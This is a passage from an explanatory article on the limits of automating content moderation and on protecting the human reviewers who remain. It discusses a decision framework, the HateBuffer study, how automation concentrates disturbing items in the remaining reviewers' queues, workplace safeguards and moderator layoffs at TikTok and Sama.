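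Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Financial Times reported that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason. The employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs. Their account justifies asking for error rates by language, but it can't show how common the errors are.

### Four questions to ask

A developer can decide whether to leave a judgment to a model by asking four questions:

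1. Is the rule written down, including its exceptions? If not, people have to decide it first. A model can then apply it.
2. Do informed people agree on how it applies? To find out, the developer can have several people label the same cases separately. If they disagree, the developer has to work out whether the cause is error, an unclear rule or different values.
3. Is the case familiar? A model's test results say little about kinds of content that weren't in the test, so unfamiliar cases should go to a person.
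4. Can someone reverse an error before it does lasting harm? If not, a model can recommend a decision, but a person should make it.

If all four answers are yes, the model can decide and people can check a sample of its decisions. The table applies the questions to some of the cases above and, for comparison, to ordinary gore. The answers are rough, and a company with different rules might answer differently.

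| Judgment | Rule written? | Agreement? | Familiar? | Reversible? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a video shows ordinary gore | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually | Model |
| Whether a slur is reclaimed | Partly | Varies | Yes | Usually | Community members |
| What to do about fake war footage | Partly | Unclear | No | Often too late | People set a rule first |
| Whether a chatbot must say it is an AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | People set a rule first |
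| Whether to report a user to the police | Yes | Varies | Varies | No | A person, with a model's help |

None of the questions is about how disturbing the content is. Ordinary gore is among the worst material to watch but also among the easiest to leave to a model. A friendly post with a reclaimed slur may still need a person to judge it. Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on the company as well as the content. A wrongly deleted account is easy to restore in principle, but Rodney's was restored only after a newspaper asked about it.

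## How to limit the exposure that remains

Generated content can also disturb the people who check it. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) asked eight people to rate 1,500 images made by five open models. Most of the images came from news captions that a language model had rewritten as requests for gore, sexual content, self-harm and other harmful scenes. The raters found problematic violence in 89.2% of the images made from gore prompts. They rated 46.8% "extreme," defined in their instructions as very likely to distress the viewer.

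Across all the prompts, about 174 images showed extreme violence. Each image got about four ratings, so a typical rater saw half of the images, including about 87 of the extremely violent ones. The paper reports no measure of the raters' distress.

The raters knew that every image was generated, which may have made the images less upsetting. But people in the virtual obedience experiment showed stress even though they knew it wasn't real. The raters also judged 30.9% of the harmful images from the FLUX.1-dev model to be clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

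Software could hide the worst images until a person chooses to look. In the same study, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 68.6% of the violent images but only 14.9% of those showing self-harm. However, it usually ranked self-harm images above other images (AUROC 0.95), so a lower threshold would catch many more. A low threshold is acceptable here because a false alarm only means that a person has to click to see a harmless image.

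### Sending people only uncertain cases

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to show people fewer items. A platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 for harm, publish those below 0.05 and send the rest to human reviewers. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that YouTube and Spotify hold ambiguous comments for human review in roughly this way.

The share of removals left to people varies widely between companies. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report from X in which people handled 99.75% of the hateful posts it removed. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that, according to TikTok, automated tools removed more than 97% of the 188 million videos it took down in the second quarter of 2026. The two companies may count differently, and their figures cover different kinds of content.

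Park and colleagues cite no measurement of how this sorting affects reviewers' distress. The effect probably depends on what the software finds difficult. Obvious gore gets a high score and never reaches a person, but footage of a bombing may get a middling one because it could be news. Reviewers still have to audit a random sample of the software's confident decisions.

### Blurring, grayscale and summaries

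In the experiments that Park and colleagues review, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that blurring images and removing their color led moderators to feel more positive emotions without making them less accurate. Das and colleagues (2020) let moderators reveal blurred parts as needed, which reduced distress further. For video, Dokyun Lee and colleagues (2024) found that blurring and grayscale kept accuracy about the same, and that people found a cartoon effect helpful against negative emotions. These experiments measured reactions to a moderation task, so they can't show whether blurring prevents illness over years of work.

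A model can also describe an image in words, so the reviewer needs to open the original only if the description isn't enough. The closest evidence Park and colleagues cite is about text. People who received hostile replies to their own posts said they felt less affected when they could read a summary first. That result may not carry over to moderators or images.

A summary can also leave out the detail that matters. OpenAI's tool flagged only 4.3% of the hateful images in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, who suggest that misspelled or distorted words may have hidden part of the images' meaning from moderation software. If the model that writes the summary misses a slur on a banner, the reviewer won't know to open the image.

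### Softened wording

Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, which applies the same idea to hate speech by covering the target's name and replacing offensive words with milder ones. They tested it on 80 people who acted as moderators for a fictional news site. Each person judged 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful.

A control group of 20 saw the original comments with the target and offensive words marked. Three other groups of 20 saw the comments with the target hidden, the wording softened by GPT-4o, or both. Only the group with both changes could click to reveal the originals. The table shows how mood, on a scale from −24 to +24, and fatigue changed from before the task to after it.

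| What the group saw | Change in mood | Change in fatigue | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original comments | −10.1 | +6.5 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Hidden targets | −8.0 | +4.0 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Softened wording | −10.2 | +5.6 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | −10.7 | +6.8 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

Every group felt considerably worse afterward, and HateBuffer made no significant difference to mood or fatigue. But with only 20 people per group, the study probably couldn't have detected a difference in mood of less than about six points. The differences in accuracy and recall weren't significant either, so the higher recall in the last two groups may be due to chance.

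Three-quarters of the participants who saw only softened wording nevertheless said it protected their well-being. Park and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't show up in the mood scores. People spent 44% longer on the task with softened wording, and many tried to work out the original insult, which takes effort. The session was also short, and only 11 of the 80 participants had ever moderated an online community, so results could differ for professionals working full shifts.

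Hiding or softening words also removed evidence that participants needed to judge comments. In interviews, some participants who had worked with only hidden targets or only softened wording reviewed their decisions and wanted to delete comments they had kept. Those comments often contained slurs that the system had covered or replaced with neutral terms. Letting people reveal the original text solves this problem, but half of the interviewed participants who had that option used it often.

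Softened wording could also distort training data. On a five-point scale, the control group rated the severity of the hateful comments 3.94 on average, while the other groups' averages were between 3.56 and 3.66. If developers used the lower ratings as gold labels, a classifier would learn to rate the original comments as milder than readers find them. Labelers who rate severity therefore need to see the original, or developers have to correct for the difference.

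### The concentration problem

Automation can reduce the total amount of disturbing content that people see while making each remaining hour of review worse. Telus, a contractor that moderates for TikTok, estimates that less than 5% of what its moderators review there is disturbing (Perrigo, *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers*, 2025). Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day, 500 of them disturbing, and each moderator can review 1,000. Ten moderators would each see about 50 disturbing items a day. Suppose the company then automates the easiest 90% of the queue, but the software takes only 60% of the disturbing items because many of the worst are hard to judge. The one moderator still needed would see the remaining 200 each day.

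| | Before automation | After, with one moderator | After, with four moderators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items that people review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disturbing items among them | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that is disturbing | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Moderators | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Disturbing items per moderator per day | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Part of the shift spent reviewing | All | All | A quarter |

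Total exposure falls by 60%, but the one moderator still needed for the work sees four times as many disturbing items a day as before. In general, if automation removes a share *a* of all items and a share *d* of the disturbing ones, the disturbing share of the queue is multiplied by

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*)

which is 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the example. Each hour gets worse whenever *d* is smaller than *a*. Here the software would have to take more than 90% of the disturbing items to make the remaining work milder.

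The company can avoid raising anyone's daily exposure by keeping four moderators, who spend a quarter of each shift reviewing and the rest on other work. Although reviewing fell by 90%, the company can then cut the team by only 60%, the share of disturbing items that automation removed. This assumes that every item takes equally long to review, but moderators would probably spend longer on difficult items and so see fewer per hour.

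Some moderators might accept work concentrated on severe cases. Park and colleagues cite interviews in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones took more time and mental effort. That preference doesn't show which is better for their health.

If automated tools removed more than 97% of the 188 million videos TikTok took down in three months, people were still involved in removing up to 5.6 million, or about 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator whom Elton interviewed, said moderators deal with what the software misses, including terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation and "pornography, and lots of it." One account can't show whether the mix of content moderators see has become worse as automation has grown.

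### Limits, breaks and the right to refuse

In June 2025 a global alliance of moderators' unions published eight demands. According to Perrigo, they include limits on daily exposure to traumatic content, an end to unrealistic quotas, mental health training, and round-the-clock support for at least two years after a moderator leaves. The unions also want living wages, protections for migrant workers, a say in how the workplace is run, and the right to organize.

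OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends that employers cap the hours people spend on the most burdensome content, rotate them to neutral tasks and schedule mandatory breaks. It also recommends blurring images, muting sound automatically and using small preview windows. Moderators should be able to skip or reassign particularly disturbing items without penalty, and counseling should be confidential and separate from performance reviews.

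A limit on hours can fail to reduce exposure if a larger share of the items is disturbing. In the example above, someone who reviews for two hours after automation sees as many disturbing items as someone who reviewed for eight hours before it. An employer could instead limit the number of disturbing items each person sees, using a classifier's scores to count them. The count would leave out any items the classifier misses.

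The evidence for these measures is mixed. OSHwiki cites a survey of 160 moderators in which access to a dedicated well-being service reduced some of the harm. In one experiment that Park and colleagues describe, people labeling videos of car accidents had fewer negative emotions if they watched pleasant videos during breaks. In another, cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

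Telus told Perrigo that it believed it already met all eight demands and that its moderators had to take at least 90 minutes of breaks per eight-hour shift. Berfin Sirin Tunc, who moderates TikTok for Telus in Turkey, said she had 150 minutes a week for "wellness breaks" and felt pressure to get back to work. The company's figure may also include ordinary rest and meal breaks. Tunc said she earned a little over $4 an hour, and many workers told Perrigo that a living wage would be among the most welcome changes.

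Pay and quotas can undermine the other protections. A moderator who has to clear a fixed number of comments can't easily use an interface that takes 44% longer. OSHwiki warns that workers may bypass safeguards to earn more, and says companies have to prevent this. It also notes that EU workplace safety law generally doesn't cover self-employed reviewers, who remain responsible for their own safety even if the client has introduced protections.

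### Lost jobs

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports further cuts in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, and Delo.ua's *Епоха ШІ забирає роботу* reports that around 300 jobs are to go in Dublin. TikTok presented cuts to its moderation teams as part of a move to AI, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*.

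Nobody knows how many moderators remain across the industry, because there are no official statistics on them. OSHwiki cites investigations that found that their number was large and still growing, even though software makes more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Those findings may predate the latest cuts.

A company can reduce exposure without dismissing everyone whose reviewing it automates, if it is willing to pay for a larger team, like the four moderators in the example above. This is one answer to the writer Charles Arthur, quoted by Heer, who objects that critics condemn companies for traumatizing moderators and then complain about lost jobs when AI takes over.

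Some recent dismissals have causes other than automation. In April 2026 Sama, the firm whose workers had labeled text for OpenAI, announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people. Sama said that Meta had ended its work with the Nairobi office and that talks to save the jobs had failed (Citizen Digital, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, 2026). Annepeace Alwala, Sama's head in Kenya, said such changes were common in the industry. The workers received six days' notice (Booth, *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract*, 2026). Activists said the dismissals showed how insecure technology jobs are in poorer countries.

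Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after newspapers published Sama workers' complaints about having to watch explicit footage from Meta's smart glasses. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints led to the decision, but workers who have seen this happen may hesitate to use a contractual right to refuse harmful content.

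Perrigo writes that Meta had also switched contractors earlier, after TIME revealed poor conditions at a Facebook moderation site in Kenya and two lawsuits followed. The new firm was in Ghana, where pay and conditions were reportedly worse. Protections that apply to only one contractor may therefore be lost when the client moves the work.
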